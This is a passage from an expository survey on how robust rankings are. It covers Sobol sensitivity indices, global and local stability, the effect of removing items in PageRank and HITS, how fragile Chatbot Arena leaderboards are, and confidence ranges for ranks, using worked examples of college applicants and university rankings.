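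Changes to the weights can also cancel each other out. Standke and colleagues give an example with four items and two attributes, each with a weight of 1. Doubling either weight alone reverses the order of three pairs of items, but doubling both leaves the ranking unchanged because only the ratio of the weights matters.

Some published robustness checks change one part of the ranking method at a time, while others change several together. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which ranks countries by how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, tests its weights and its averaging formula separately. The rank correlation with the original list stayed above 0.99 when the weights moved by up to five percentage points, and was 0.982 with a geometric mean. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) combines each of seven calculation methods with each of three sets of weights.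 *Maritime Connectivity Vulnerability Index* (2026) changes the weights, data and scaling together in each of 1,000 runs, and every run has a rank correlation above 0.95 with the original.

Two rankings can correlate highly overall and still differ in who falls above a cut-off. Swapping Eli and Fay changes who gets an interview, even though the new list has a rank correlation of 0.976 with the college's original. The maritime index's ranks were least certain in the middle of the list, where economies have similar scores, so an overall correlation is a poor guide to which economies would make a cut-off placed there.

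### Variance-based indices

When many factors vary together, the analyst needs a way to find out which ones matter. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed two methods for composite indicators, which combine many measures into one score. Uncertainty analysis measures how much the results vary when the builder's choices vary. Sensitivity analysis then estimates how much of that variation comes from each choice.

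The usual tools are two indices named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let y be an outcome, such as UCLA's rank, and let xᵢ be one factor.

First-order index: Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

Total index: Tᵢ = E[V(y | every factor except xᵢ)] / V(y)

E stands for an average and V for a variance. For the first-order index, the analyst fixes the factor at each of its settings in turn, averages the outcome over everything else, and measures how much those averages vary. For the total index, the analyst fixes everything else and measures how much the outcome varies when only this factor changes. The gap between the two indices is the part of the variance that comes from the factor's interactions with other factors.

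UCLA's four ranks give a small example, if each combination is equally likely. Its average rank is 19 with the weighted average and 30.5 with the geometric mean. These two average ranks have a variance of 33.1, and all four ranks have a variance of 50.2, so the first-order index for the formula is 33.1/50.2 = 0.66. The table shows the same calculation for the other two examples.

| Outcome | Factor | First-order | Total |
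|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA's rank | Weights | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| UCLA's rank | Formula | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Whether Fay gets an interview | Ninth applicant | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Whether Fay gets an interview | Scaling | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Pairs reversed in Standke and colleagues' example | Either weight | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the weights account for all the variation even though their first-order index is 0, so analysts should calculate both indices. For UCLA, the choice of formula matters more than the choice of weights, and the interaction is small compared with either.

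The analyst recalculates the ranking many times with random settings and estimates the indices from the results. *Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in the COINr software manual, gives the rule of thumb that a small share of the uncertain choices often causes most of the uncertainty in the results. *A new estimator for Sensitivity analysis of model output* applied the method to the weights and missing data in an index of how ready businesses are for electronic commerce, and obtained extra estimates from the same runs.

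The same arithmetic can measure the influence of attributes. Paruolo and colleagues use the first-order index to estimate how much the scores would vary if every university had, for instance, the same graduation rate. An outsider can do this because it requires only the published scores and attributes. They call the other use, varying the builder's choices, "invasive" because the analyst has to specify the alternatives.

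Attributes are usually correlated, which makes the indices harder to interpret. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which scores organisations on how efficiently they use AI models, reports a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48 for one of its measures. The total index can't be smaller than the first-order index when inputs are independent, and the paper attributes the reversal to the measure's correlation with another. It therefore treats all its indices as approximate. Weights that must add up to 1 are also correlated, because raising one means lowering others. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating each complete set of weights as one setting of a single factor.

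The indices also depend on the probability the analyst gives to each alternative. If a publisher would never use a geometric mean, giving it even odds makes the formula look more important than it is and the weights less so.

### The audit of the Global Innovation Index

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audits the Global Innovation Index every year, and its 2025 audit varied several parts of the formula at once. The index covers 139 economies and combines 78 indicators into seven categories, five for innovation inputs and two for outputs. Lagüera González and colleagues recalculated it 5,000 times. For each run, they drew a weight between 10 and 30 percent for each input category and between 40 and 60 percent for each output category. They also chose at random how to treat missing data and whether to use an arithmetic or a geometric average.

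The auditors then reported the range that contained each economy's rank in 90 percent of the runs. This range was less than ten places wide for 85 of the 139 economies and more than 20 places wide for seven. One of the seven was Brunei Darussalam, which officially ranked 88th and had a range 33 places wide. In editions up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges wider than 20 places. Lagüera González and colleagues credit the improvement to a stricter rule that requires each economy to have data for at least 66 percent of the indicators on each side of the index.

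In a separate test, the auditors kept the official weights and changed only the averaging formula and the treatment of missing data. Botswana was the only economy that moved by more than 20 places, and it did so when both changed.

These ranges do not reflect the choice of indicators, which the auditors did not vary. Yet the auditors question one indicator, a measure of how young the population is. It favours African countries and has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index. Removing it could move some economies outside their published ranges. In *Robustness Assessment for Composite Indicators*, Huergo and Saisana (2006) did test the choice of indicators, leaving out one at a time from a European index of investment in knowledge. They also reported the probability that a country ranks in the top or bottom group, which suits decisions with a cut-off. Austria, for example, had a 35 percent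 chance of being among the top five of 15 countries and no chance of being among the bottom five.

### University rankings under random weights

*How Reliable are University Rankings?* draws the weights at random 10,000 times. Caltech came first in 55 percent of the runs and Harvard in 42 percent, but Harvard had the better average rank because it never fell below 16th, while Caltech fell as low as 49th.

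Random draws can miss unusual weights, so the paper also used linear programming, which determines for certain whether any set of weights satisfies a list of conditions. Here, the weights had to add up to 1, none could be negative, and a given university had to score at least as high as every other. The random draws had put about 12 universities in first place. Linear programming showed that 45 could come first under some set of weights, including one ranked 553rd at the start. Requiring a clear lead instead of allowing ties reduced the number to 28.

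Many of those weights would be hard to defend. The most even set that puts the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill first gives six of the eleven attributes no weight. Equal weights of 9.09 percent put Caltech first, but changing them slightly, to between 8.61 and 9.93 percent, can put Harvard first, and nobody could say that one set is right and the other wrong.

*Rickety numbers* (Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli, 2011) examined the best-known world university rankings, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University's, and found them sensitive both to the choice of indicators and to how the publisher combines them. The paper concludes that such rankings are unreliable, and its evidence is convincing for first place. Its simulations agree more about the leading group, since each of the ten universities with the highest average scores was in the top twenty in at least 96 percent of the runs.

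### Global stability

Global stability measures how much a ranking depends on its weights. It is the share of allowed weightings that put the whole list in exactly the same order. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* explains it geometrically. For any two items, the weightings that give them equal scores form a boundary, with a different item ahead on each side. Together, these boundaries divide the space of weightings into regions, and every weighting within a region gives the same order. A ranking's stability is the size of its region divided by the size of the whole space. When there are too many attributes to calculate this exactly, the analyst can draw weightings at random and count how often the order recurs.

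In the essay sweep, the boundaries are at 1/3 and 0.6, so the college's order has a stability of 1/3. Allowing other weightings gives very different stability values for the same ranking.

| Weightings allowed | Same order of all eight | Same four interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Essay from 0.15 to 0.25, rest split equally | 100% | 100% |
| Essay from 0 to 1, rest split equally | 33% | 100% |
| Each weight within 0.05 of its stated value | 50% | 50% |
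| Any non-negative weights adding up to 1 | 4% | 50% |

A stability figure therefore means little without the range of weightings. *On Obtaining Stable Rankings* lets the user set this range as a maximum distance from a preferred weighting or as a list of conditions. For example, a personnel officer might want aptitude to count about twice as much as experience and accept any ratio within 20 percent of 2.

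The paper illustrates stability with the CSMetrics department ranking, which combines measured and predicted citations. Suppose the publisher gives measured citations a weight of 0.3, which puts Cornell 11th. That order has a stability of 0.3 percent, no more than the average for the 336 possible orders. The most stable order has a stability of 2 percent and puts Cornell tenth, but it requires a weight of 0.608. Cornell could reasonably ask the publisher to justify its choice of weight.

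Low stability may suggest that a publisher picked the weights to get a particular result, but it is far from proof. The college's round weights don't look chosen to produce a particular order, yet its order has a stability of only 4 percent among all weightings. *Responsible Scoring Mechanisms Through Function Sampling* (2019) drew 10,000 weightings around a reference ranking's own weights and found that the reference ranking was not among the 100 most stable orders. In a long list with many near-ties, any exact order is likely to be rare.

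*The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) addresses this by giving partial credit to similar rankings. The user chooses a measure of distance between two rankings, such as the number of pairs in a different order. Each allowed weighting then gets a credit of e^(−distance), which is 1 if it produces an identical ranking and falls towards 0 as the rankings diverge. General stability is the average credit. It equals the original measure if only identical rankings get credit, and the last column of the table above if any ranking with the same top four gets full credit.

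One of their examples has six job candidates, A to F, with marks for aptitude and experience. The order A, B, C, D, E, F holds only while aptitude has between about 47 and 48 percent of the weight. This order would count as very unstable under the original measure. But only C and D change places on one side of that range, and only E and F on the other. A and B stay in the top two places throughout, so an employer with two jobs to fill would choose the same candidates.

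Choosing a distance is another judgement, and an analyst who tries several could pick the one that makes a ranking look best. Chen and Jagadish also warn that stability does not show which ranking is most appropriate. In the college's essay sweep, for example, the most stable order puts Kat last and requires the essay to have more than 60 percent of the weight. Among all weightings, the order that gives Fay the fourth interview is twice as stable as the one that gives it to Eli, but this is because it holds whether the SAT or the essay has the lowest weight, which is no reason to think that Fay is the better candidate.

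### How much each weight contributes

Global stability treats the weights as a set, whereas Standke and colleagues' Shapley values, described earlier, show what each weight contributes. Their example with four items shows that these contributions depend on the outcome being measured. The fourth item has 0 for the first attribute and 39 for the second, and comes last when both weights are 1. Suppose each weight could equally well have been 2. If the outcome is the number of pairs that change order, the two weights are equally important. If it is the fourth item's position, the item is 0.75 places lower than its average over the four possible weightings, because the low second weight lowers it by 1.125 places and the low first weight raises it by 0.375.

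The same calculation can explain Eli's interview. Suppose the college could equally well have given the GPA, the SAT, or both a weight of 5 instead of 4, with the essay's weight fixed at 2. Eli gets the interview in three of the four combinations, so the actual weights raise Eli's chance from 0.75 to 1. Keeping the GPA's weight at 4 contributes +0.375 to this change, and keeping the SAT's at 4 contributes −0.125.

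The choice of outcome also affects how hard the calculation is. The total number of reordered pairs and the position of one item can both be calculated by comparing items two at a time. So for a weighted sum, a computer can find their exact values efficiently when the marks and weights are whole numbers of moderate size. This method doesn't work for the largest change in any item's rank, which depends on many comparisons at once.

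Their analysis of exact computation assumes that the weights vary independently, which is a problem for formulas whose weights must add up to 1. In the four-item example, weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranker as 2 and 2, so the original ranking has half the probability even though it is only one of three distinct rankings. An analyst who counted each distinct ranking once would get different contributions. Random sampling still works when the weights depend on one another, so this is mainly a reason to choose the alternatives carefully.

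### Simulating the pool

All these tests keep the same candidates or change a few of them. Yuan and Dasgupta's workflow generates whole new pools, so the analyst can check whether a result would hold for different applicants from the same groups.

The user can take the settings for each group from sources such as census data or reports on SAT results. The program draws candidates at random from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with those settings, rescales each attribute to the range 0 to 1, and ranks the candidates by a weighted sum. The box plots described earlier show how much the attributes' average contributions vary between runs.

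In their example, groups A and B have 40 candidates each, and two attributes each have a weight of 0.5. Attribute 1 has a mean of 8 in group A and 5 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. (The text gives 5 as the mean of group B's attribute 2, but this seems to be a slip, since the explanation of the results relies on group B having lower values of attribute 1.) The two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 in group A and are uncorrelated in group B. The program ran the simulation 200 times.

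Group A took most of the high places, as expected from the settings, despite random variation between runs. The formula gives both attributes the same weight and treats both groups identically, but the attributes' contributions differed by group. Attribute 1 contributed more than attribute 2 in the top 40 as a whole and among its group A candidates, while attribute 2 contributed more among those from group B. Group B candidates tended to have low values of attribute 1, so they needed high values of attribute 2 to reach the top 40.

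That pattern appeared with both ordinary Shapley values and the version that divides each contribution by the sum of all scores. In the relevance-based version, group B's contributions almost vanished, because the exponent p = 20 concentrates relevance in the top places, where group B had few candidates. Someone who saw only the chart for that version might conclude that group B's attributes hardly matter to the ranker. The exponent is a setting of the explanation, so an analyst should vary it like any other factor.

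Yuan and Dasgupta acknowledge that the workflow handles only two attributes, Gaussian data and weighted sums. Real marks often cluster at the top of the scale, as the college's do, and a Gaussian distribution can't reproduce the resulting ties. Rescaling also uses the highest and lowest values in each random pool as the ends of the scale, so one extreme candidate changes how much a mark adds to everyone else's score, as the college's ninth applicant did.

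The 200 runs all use the same group means, correlations and weights, so the spread in the charts reflects only random sampling. To learn how sensitive the result is to those settings, the user has to move a control and rerun the simulation, which in practice usually means changing one factor at a time. In the example, group A has both a higher mean and a stronger correlation, and a single scenario can't separate their effects.

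A joint design could vary the gap between the group means, the correlation in group A, the weights and the rank range together. Two settings for each would give 16 combinations, and running each combination 200 times would take 3,200 small simulations. The analyst could then calculate first-order and total sensitivity indices for group B's share of the top places, and see whether the difference in means is enough to explain that share or whether the correlation matters too.

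## Varying the data behind a ranking

Simulated pools show how a formula would treat other applicants. An analyst may also need to know how easily an applicant's position in the existing list could change, since one doubtful mark or the presence of one competitor may have decided it. To find out, the analyst keeps the ranker fixed and changes the recorded data, either by altering one item's values or by removing items.

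### Changing one item

*Local Stability of Rankings* (Campbell and Moskovitch, 2026) introduces the idea with a ranking of invented universities. Each university's score is a geometric mean of its publication counts, with systems research weighted more than twice as heavily as AI.

| University | AI publications | Systems publications | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakefront | 44 | 36 | 39.2 |
| Dempster | 42 | 35 | 37.9 |
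| Western Polytechnic | 43 | 33 | 36.7 |
| Prairie | 23 | 25 | 25.4 |

Lakefront would drop from first to third if it had four fewer systems publications, but it would have to lose 17 to drop to fourth. The top three form a dense region, a run of neighbouring items so similar that small changes reorder them. A student with offers from several universities in one dense region could reasonably ignore their order and choose by location.

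Local stability measures how secure one item's place is, in four steps:

1. The analyst sets the largest reasonable change to each attribute, up or down. For the invented universities, this might be 5 AI publications and 3 systems publications.
2. The analyst chooses k, the number of places the item may move before the move counts as significant. A change that moves the item further is k-unstable.
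3. A change belongs to the stable zone if it is not k-unstable and no change that is as small or smaller in every attribute, in any direction, is k-unstable either.
4. Local stability is the share of the reasonable changes that lie in the stable zone.

With those limits, Lakefront's local stability is about 0.27 for k = 0 and 0.82 for k = 1. For k = 2 it is 1, because no reasonable change can move Lakefront below third place.

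The third step makes the measure stricter than it may look. Suppose each of Dia's three marks at the college could be wrong by up to half a mark. If all such errors are equally likely, 73 percent of them leave Dia in third place, often because a gain in one mark cancels a loss in another. Yet Dia's local stability for k = 0 is only 0.29. Adding 0.4 to the GPA and taking 0.4 from the SAT doesn't change Dia's rank, but this change lies outside the stable zone because taking 0.4 from both would put Dia behind Eli and Fay. A low local stability therefore means that some small change would move the item, though most small changes may not.

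### Estimating the stable zone

Campbell and Moskovitch prove that finding the exact edge of the stable zone is at least as hard as a counting problem for which nobody knows an efficient method. Their program estimates the edge by sampling, so the analyst only needs to be able to query the ranker.

The program draws random reasonable changes, applies each one to the item, and records which are k-unstable. The smallest unstable changes mark the estimated edge of the zone. The program then draws new changes from inside that edge and counts the unstable ones. If there are too many, it uses them to redraw the edge and repeats the check.

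The number of samples for this check comes from a standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality:

N = ln(1/δ) / (2η²)

With N samples, the true share of unstable changes exceeds the observed share by more than η with probability at most δ. Campbell and Moskovitch set η to 0.01 and δ to 0.05, which requires about 15,000 samples. If no more than 4 percent of these are unstable, the analyst can be 95 percent sure that at least 95 percent of the zone is harmless. That confidence applies to a single check, and the overall confidence is somewhat lower because the program may run up to 20 checks, stopping at the first success.

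The program can miss unstable changes but cannot report false ones, so it tends to overestimate an item's stability. An analyst can therefore trust a very low stability estimate more than a high one.

For many rankers, changing one item leaves the others in the same order, so the program only has to compare the changed item with the items k + 1 places above and below it, however long the list is. The number of attributes is a bigger problem, because with more than six, the improved program was sometimes slower than the basic version.

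### Basketball players and computer science departments

Campbell and Moskovitch first applied the method to a ranking of the top 100 basketball players of the 2023–24 season. The website that published the ranking does not explain how it ranks players, so they trained a surrogate on five season totals, such as points and rebounds. They let each total change by about 5 percent of the largest difference between players.

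Nikola Jokić came first, with a local stability of 0.02 for k = 0 and 0.36 for k = 2. In one example, he fell to second after gaining 10 points on his actual 2,085 and losing three of his 976 rebounds, a steal, a block and about half an assist. Campbell and Moskovitch suggest that Luka Dončić, who was certain to stay in the top four, would be a more justifiable choice as most valuable player.

That advice relies too much on the surrogate. The surrogate adds up the outputs of many decision trees, which jump when a value crosses a threshold, so losing three rebounds may change its output but not the website's ranking. Another suggestion is to change the formula until the chosen player's place is more stable, which would let someone pick a winner and then choose a formula to produce that result.

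Their finding about Joel Embiid is more useful. His local stability was very low for every k they tried, and even very small changes pushed him out of the top ten. Injuries had limited him to 39 games, while most other players had more than 70, so his totals resembled those of players much lower in the list. Campbell and Moskovitch conclude that the surrogate had overfitted, in effect memorising his place instead of learning a rule that explained it. An analyst who has only published lists could use the same test to find places that a surrogate has in effect memorised.

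The second case was the ranking of computer science departments that Pliatsika and colleagues used for ShaRP. Its formula is known, and the reasonable changes were about four publications in AI and one in each other field. Credit for each publication is divided among its authors, so the counts can be fractions. Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois kept first and second place under every reasonable change. With k = 3, all of the top ten departments had a local stability above one half, and with k = 5 or more, all were fully stable.

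The places from fifth to eighth are much less secure. Georgia Tech, in fifth place, would drop to eighth with one fewer systems paper. Its score is 11.58, against 11.56 for Stanford in sixth place, a gap worth less than a tenth of a systems paper. ShaRP may correctly explain why Georgia Tech ranks above Stanford, but the difference is tiny, so it makes sense to check an item's local stability before explaining its rank.

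Campbell and Moskovitch find dense regions automatically by estimating an item's local stability for each k and looking for the first large jump. Stanford's local stability is almost zero at k = 0, 0.29 at k = 1 and 0.83 at k = 2. Their method chose k = 1, although the larger jump at k = 2 fits the group of four better. On an artificial list of 100 items, it found the right k every time, but the dense regions in that list were separated by equal gaps, which makes them easy to find.

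### Who decides which changes are reasonable

The user decides which changes to the data count as reasonable, and this choice can determine the result. The table shows how the local stability of Dia and Osi depends on how large the error in each mark could be.

| Largest change in each mark | Dia, k = 0 | Dia, k = 2 | Osi, k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 1 |
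| 1 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.96 |

Dia's third place looks secure in the first row but almost arbitrary in the last row. Osi's last place is secure in every row. Eli's fourth place depends on a tie with Fay, so its local stability for k = 0 is zero whatever limits the college sets.

A ranking looks more reliable when the changes are small, so a publisher or a critic could choose a size that suits their case. The 5 percent rule depends on the most extreme items, which makes it less neutral than it seems. Carnegie Mellon has 71.4 adjusted AI publications, and the next highest count in the top ten is 46.1. Without Carnegie Mellon, the changes under this rule would probably be smaller, and every other department would look more stable.

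It is better to base the limits on evidence about the data. For the essay, the college could have two readers mark the same scripts and measure how much their marks differ. For publication counts, an analyst could use the usual year-to-year variation. Without such evidence, the analyst can report results for several limits, as in the table.

Even with good limits, the method makes two assumptions. It changes one item while keeping the others fixed, which Campbell and Moskovitch call a best-case analysis because errors in the other items would usually make the order less secure. It also lets every attribute change independently, although a department that loses a research group may lose publications in several fields at once.

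### Local and global stability can disagree

Global stability, the share of allowed weightings that reproduce the whole order, can differ greatly from local stability on the same list. On an artificial list with clear dense regions, Campbell and Moskovitch found a global stability of 0.03 and an average local stability of 0.45. In a dense region, a small change in the weights can swap two neighbours. Any such swap counts as a different ranking under global stability, but it doesn't affect local stability if k covers the region.

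They then built a list of ten items in which each item beats the next by one point on both attributes. No set of positive weights can change this order, so its global stability is 1. Yet no item had a local stability above 0.08 unless k covered the entire list.

This second contrast depends heavily on how large the reasonable changes are. For an item in the middle of the list to score 0.08 or less even at k = 0, each attribute must be able to change by at least five points, although the whole list spans only nine. For the top item to score that low at k = 8, each attribute must be able to change by at least 45 points. If the changes were limited to half a point, every item would be fully stable. The two measures do differ, since one concerns the formula and the other the data, but this example exaggerates how much their results would differ in practice.

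### Removing an item from a link-based ranking

In a link-based ranking, an item's place depends on other items' links as well as its own data, so the natural test is to remove an item and see what happens to the rest. In symbols, each round of the PageRank calculation is

r = cAr + (1 − c)t

where r is the list of scores, A represents the links, c is usually 0.85 and (1 − c)t is the small amount added for every page. Removing a page has two opposite effects. The pages it linked to lose its contribution, while pages that shared an incoming link with it now receive a larger part of that link's score. Both effects then spread along further links. In HITS, the removed page takes its hub and authority scores out of its neighbours' sums, and this spreads in the same way.

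For each removal, Xie and colleagues' tool adds up how many places the other items move, ignoring direction. They call this total the removed item's sensitivity index. The tool also totals rises and falls separately for each group, so an analyst can look for an item whose removal would harm one group and help another.

Selecting an item opens several linked views. A bar chart places a bar at each remaining item's old rank, with its height showing the change in rank. Two ring charts compare the groups' shares of the top-k before and after the removal. A network diagram puts the removed item in one corner, the items it links to in the next cluster, and more distant items further away. This helps the analyst spot removals that mostly affect distant items, which would be slow to detect from the removed item's direct connections.

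In a Facebook network of 734 people ranked by PageRank, the users with the highest sensitivity index were mostly near the top. The exception was user 136, who ranked 312th but had the fourth-highest index. Removing this user changed the rank of 644 others, of whom 482 rose and 162 fell.

Most of the rises may not reflect user 136's influence. The published algorithm compares the new ranks with the original ones without closing the gap that the removed item leaves, so each of the 422 people below user 136 would move up one place even if the removal had no other effect. The 162 falls are better evidence of influence. They were also larger than the rises, and the biggest changes were among user 136's direct connections. Leaving the gap open also inflates the index of any highly ranked item, so an analyst should renumber the original list without the removed item before comparing ranks.

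A second case used links between 464 communities on the discussion site Reddit. Removing r/CalgaryFlames, a community for fans of an ice hockey team, raised 395 others in the ranking and lowered 31. No community rose more than eight places, but r/coloradoavalanche, for fans of another hockey team, fell 81. Sports communities' share of the top 50 rose from 48 to 52 percent, a difference of only two communities, even though r/CalgaryFlames was itself about sport.

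For the political blogs, Xie and colleagues played the role of someone trying to manipulate a HITS ranking without being noticed. They excluded any removal that would lower one of the top five blogs, then sorted the rest by sensitivity index. The second on the list was liberaloasis.com, which was outside the top ten. Removing it moved 368 of the 397 blogs, mostly those between 50th and 150th place, and caused the five-point fall in the liberal share of the top hundred described earlier. If the blog was in the top hundred, its disappearance accounts for one of those five points.

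The researchers looked for items with a high index, so these cases show the effects of the most influential removals rather than typical ones. The networks were also samples. Xie and colleagues dropped every blog with fewer than 30 links to keep the calculation manageable, and they acknowledge that the full data might give different results. The Facebook calculation still took more than 25 minutes.

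Faster methods may make it practical to test larger networks. *Updating Katz centrality by counting walks* (2024) estimates how scores change after a removal without recalculating them in full. In tests on artificial networks, it correctly identified the top 1 percent of items after each removal. The method would need adapting for PageRank, a related measure.

The sensitivity index is also limited to one removal at a time. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) distinguishes this from removing several items at once or in sequence. Two blogs that link to the same pages might each seem unimportant because the other remains, and only removing both would reveal their influence.

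Xie and colleagues showed the tool to four experts in a 90-minute group interview that began with a demonstration. The experts found it practical and liked the rules for excluding removals, but noted that it could not add items or change single links, and that the network diagram would become crowded. One of the four had collaborated on the project, and nobody tested whether the tool led to better judgements than the experts' usual methods.

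### Removing competitors and votes

Rankings based on contests between pairs have a similar weakness. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each competitor a strength θ and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results. Removing a competitor also removes its results, which can change the estimated strengths of the other competitors.

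Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, removed the most influential competitor from each of seven rankings. One ranking came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two AI models' answers and vote for the better one. Removing one model, which had taken part in 6.2 percent of the votes, moved 28 others, one of them by ten places. In a ranking of basketball teams, removing one team and 0.5 percent of the games moved 27 others by up to 13 places. The best predictor of a competitor's influence was how many connections it had to the rest.

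In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the top model. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th, and deleting these losses moved it into first. On MT-bench, a smaller comparison of six models with 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model took the deletion of 92 of 3,355 votes.

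Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and better questions. They also found that rankings with close scores are easier to change, and the scores of six models may simply be further apart than those of 64.

The number of votes that must be deleted to change a ranking is an estimate that depends on how well the program searches. Both teams use an approximation to choose which votes to delete and then recalculate the ranking exactly. If the order changes, those deletions are certainly enough to change it, but a smaller set might have been enough too. On WebDev Arena, which compares models at building websites, Huang and colleagues needed to delete 18 of 10,501 votes to change the leader, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 179. Differences in how they handled ties may account for part of the gap.

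### FairRankVis and near-equal scores

Xie, Ma and most of the same team later built *FairRankVis* (2021), a tool for comparing two link-based rankers on the same data. It is meant for developers who have adjusted a ranker to make it fairer and want to know who gains and who loses.

The user can define groups by several attributes at once, which reveals imbalances that grouping by one attribute can miss. For example, suppose 100 people near the same rank include 50 men and 50 women, and 50 members of each of two ethnic groups. Both splits are equal, but the men may include only 16 from one ethnic group and 34 from the other.

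The main view shows the two rankings side by side, with lines joining each item's positions. It groups items with nearly equal scores in boxes, which makes dense regions visible. In the Facebook network, PageRank gave one set of people scores between 0.0024 and 0.0027, but they filled every place from fourth to ninth. The paper calls this content bias, because people with nearly the same score get very different amounts of attention. AttriRank, a version of PageRank that also uses people's attributes, spread a similar set from fourth to tenth place.

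A third ranker, InFoRM, adjusts PageRank's results so that similar people get similar scores. In a sample from the Chinese social network Weibo, it produced larger boxes than PageRank did. Making scores more equal therefore doesn't give people equal attention if the website still shows them in a single column. To remedy this, the website could vary the order within each box between viewers.

The boxes depend on a threshold that the user sets, 0.0005 in the Facebook example and 0.0035 in the Weibo one. A ranker that shrinks every gap between scores will produce larger boxes at a fixed threshold even if the order stays the same. As with local stability, the threshold should reflect how much the scores could plausibly change.

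The tool also treats a large fall between the two rankings as a sign of individual bias. One person in the Facebook example dropped from 11th under PageRank to 21st under AttriRank. This drop alone does not show bias, because PageRank's order is not necessarily the fair one.

Six experts, two of them collaborators, tried the tool and rated it 4 out of 5 on average, though some found it hard to learn. Such comparisons are still needed as researchers develop new rankers such as *FairRARI*, which calculates PageRank scores that meet a chosen standard of group fairness. *BiaScope* (Rissaki, Scarone and colleagues, 2022) applies similar linked views to graph embeddings, which represent each item in a network as a list of numbers and are often used to make recommendations.

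### Reporting ranges of ranks

A list of single ranks hides this uncertainty. Publishers can instead give each item a range of ranks, as the US National Research Council did in its assessment of doctoral programmes.

One way to construct the ranges is to set a threshold that the difference between two scores must exceed to count as real. An item's best possible rank is then one more than the number of items clearly above it, and its worst possible rank is the length of the list minus the number clearly below it. Suppose the college sets the threshold at 0.3 points.

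| Candidate | Score | Single rank | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4.6 | 1 | 1–3 |
| Cal | 4.6 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Dia | 4.4 | 3 | 1–5 |
| Eli | 4.2 | 4 | 3–6 |
| Fay | 4.2 | 5 | 3–6 |
| Kat | 4.0 | 6 | 4–7 |
| Leo | 3.8 | 7 | 6–7 |
| Osi | 3.0 | 8 | 8 |

Only Bob and Cal are sure of a place in the top four, and only Leo and Osi are sure to miss it. The college could interview six people, or use something other than the score to choose two from Dia, Eli, Fay and Kat.

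Even if the college knew every mark exactly, Eli and Fay would still be tied. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) defines the rank of tied items as a set, so both would have the rank {4, 5}. As with local stability, the reason is that the slightest change could put either one ahead of the other.

When scores come from samples, statistical methods can set the threshold. The R package *csranks* (2024) calculates ranges of plausible ranks for countries in PISA, an international test of school pupils. At about 95 percent confidence, the United Kingdom's range in mathematics runs from 7th to 23rd, while Colombia's includes only 37th.

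The United Kingdom's range is meant for someone interested in that country alone. If a publisher printed 40 such ranges, about two would miss the true rank on average. To be 95 percent sure that every range is right, the publisher needs simultaneous ranges, which are usually wider. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) shows that Tukey's HSD, a standard test that compares all pairs while controlling the overall risk of error, can produce these ranges. Simultaneous ranges also show which items could be the best, because if every range is right, the true leader's range includes 1.

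A single rank is no more precise than a range of ranks computed from the same data, and it doesn't show readers how uncertain it is. Still, a common objection is that the ranges are too wide to be useful. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017) notes that for universities and hospitals they often make it difficult to draw any conclusion about rank. If the ranges overlap almost completely, the publisher needs better data or should sort the items into a few broad groups.

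Ranges based on sampling error, such as confidence intervals, describe what another random sample of votes might show, but they don't measure how few votes someone would have to remove to change the order. Chatbot Arena derives a version of its ranking from confidence intervals, yet Huang and colleagues found cases where deleting a few votes meant a model was no longer the sole leader. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a model had to overtake the one above it by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average, but in several datasets it still required changing less than 1 percent of the votes.

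Publishers should therefore say what the analyst varied to produce a range. The ranges in the Global Innovation Index audit reflect choices in the formula, and the PISA ranges reflect which pupils happened to take the test. For a link-based ranking, the publisher could report each item's highest and lowest place when the other items are removed one at a time.

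## Testing rankers that read text

In the tests so far, the analyst changes a number in a table or removes an item, but some rankers read text. A search engine ranks web pages by their text, and an employer can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to rank résumés. These rankers have no short list of attributes to change, because any word may count and the same skill can be described in many ways. The query or job description also affects the ranking, and with a language model, the phrasing of the instructions and the order of the résumés may too. The college's formula gives Kat a score of 4.0 wherever Kat's row is in the table, but a language model's score for Kat may change with the row's position.

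### Attribution over a whole list

ShaRP explains one item's rank by changing that item and keeping its competitors fixed, while list-wise attribution explains the order of the whole list. *RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) hides the same attribute in every item, ranks the items again, and uses Kendall's tau to measure how well the new order matches the original. Tau is the share of item pairs that appear in the same order in both lists minus the share that appear in reverse order. It runs from 1 for identical lists to −1 for reversed ones. *RankingSHAP* uses tau as the outcome in the Shapley formula, so an attribute gets a high value if the order depends heavily on it.

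They tried this on an invented ranker for job candidates. It adds up marks for skills, experience and grades, and normally multiplies the total by 0.1 if a candidate doesn't meet the job's requirements. When every candidate in a list meets the requirements, ordinary SHAP still gives them a high value, because meeting them raises each candidate's score. RankingSHAP gives them a value close to zero, because they cannot affect the order of these candidates.

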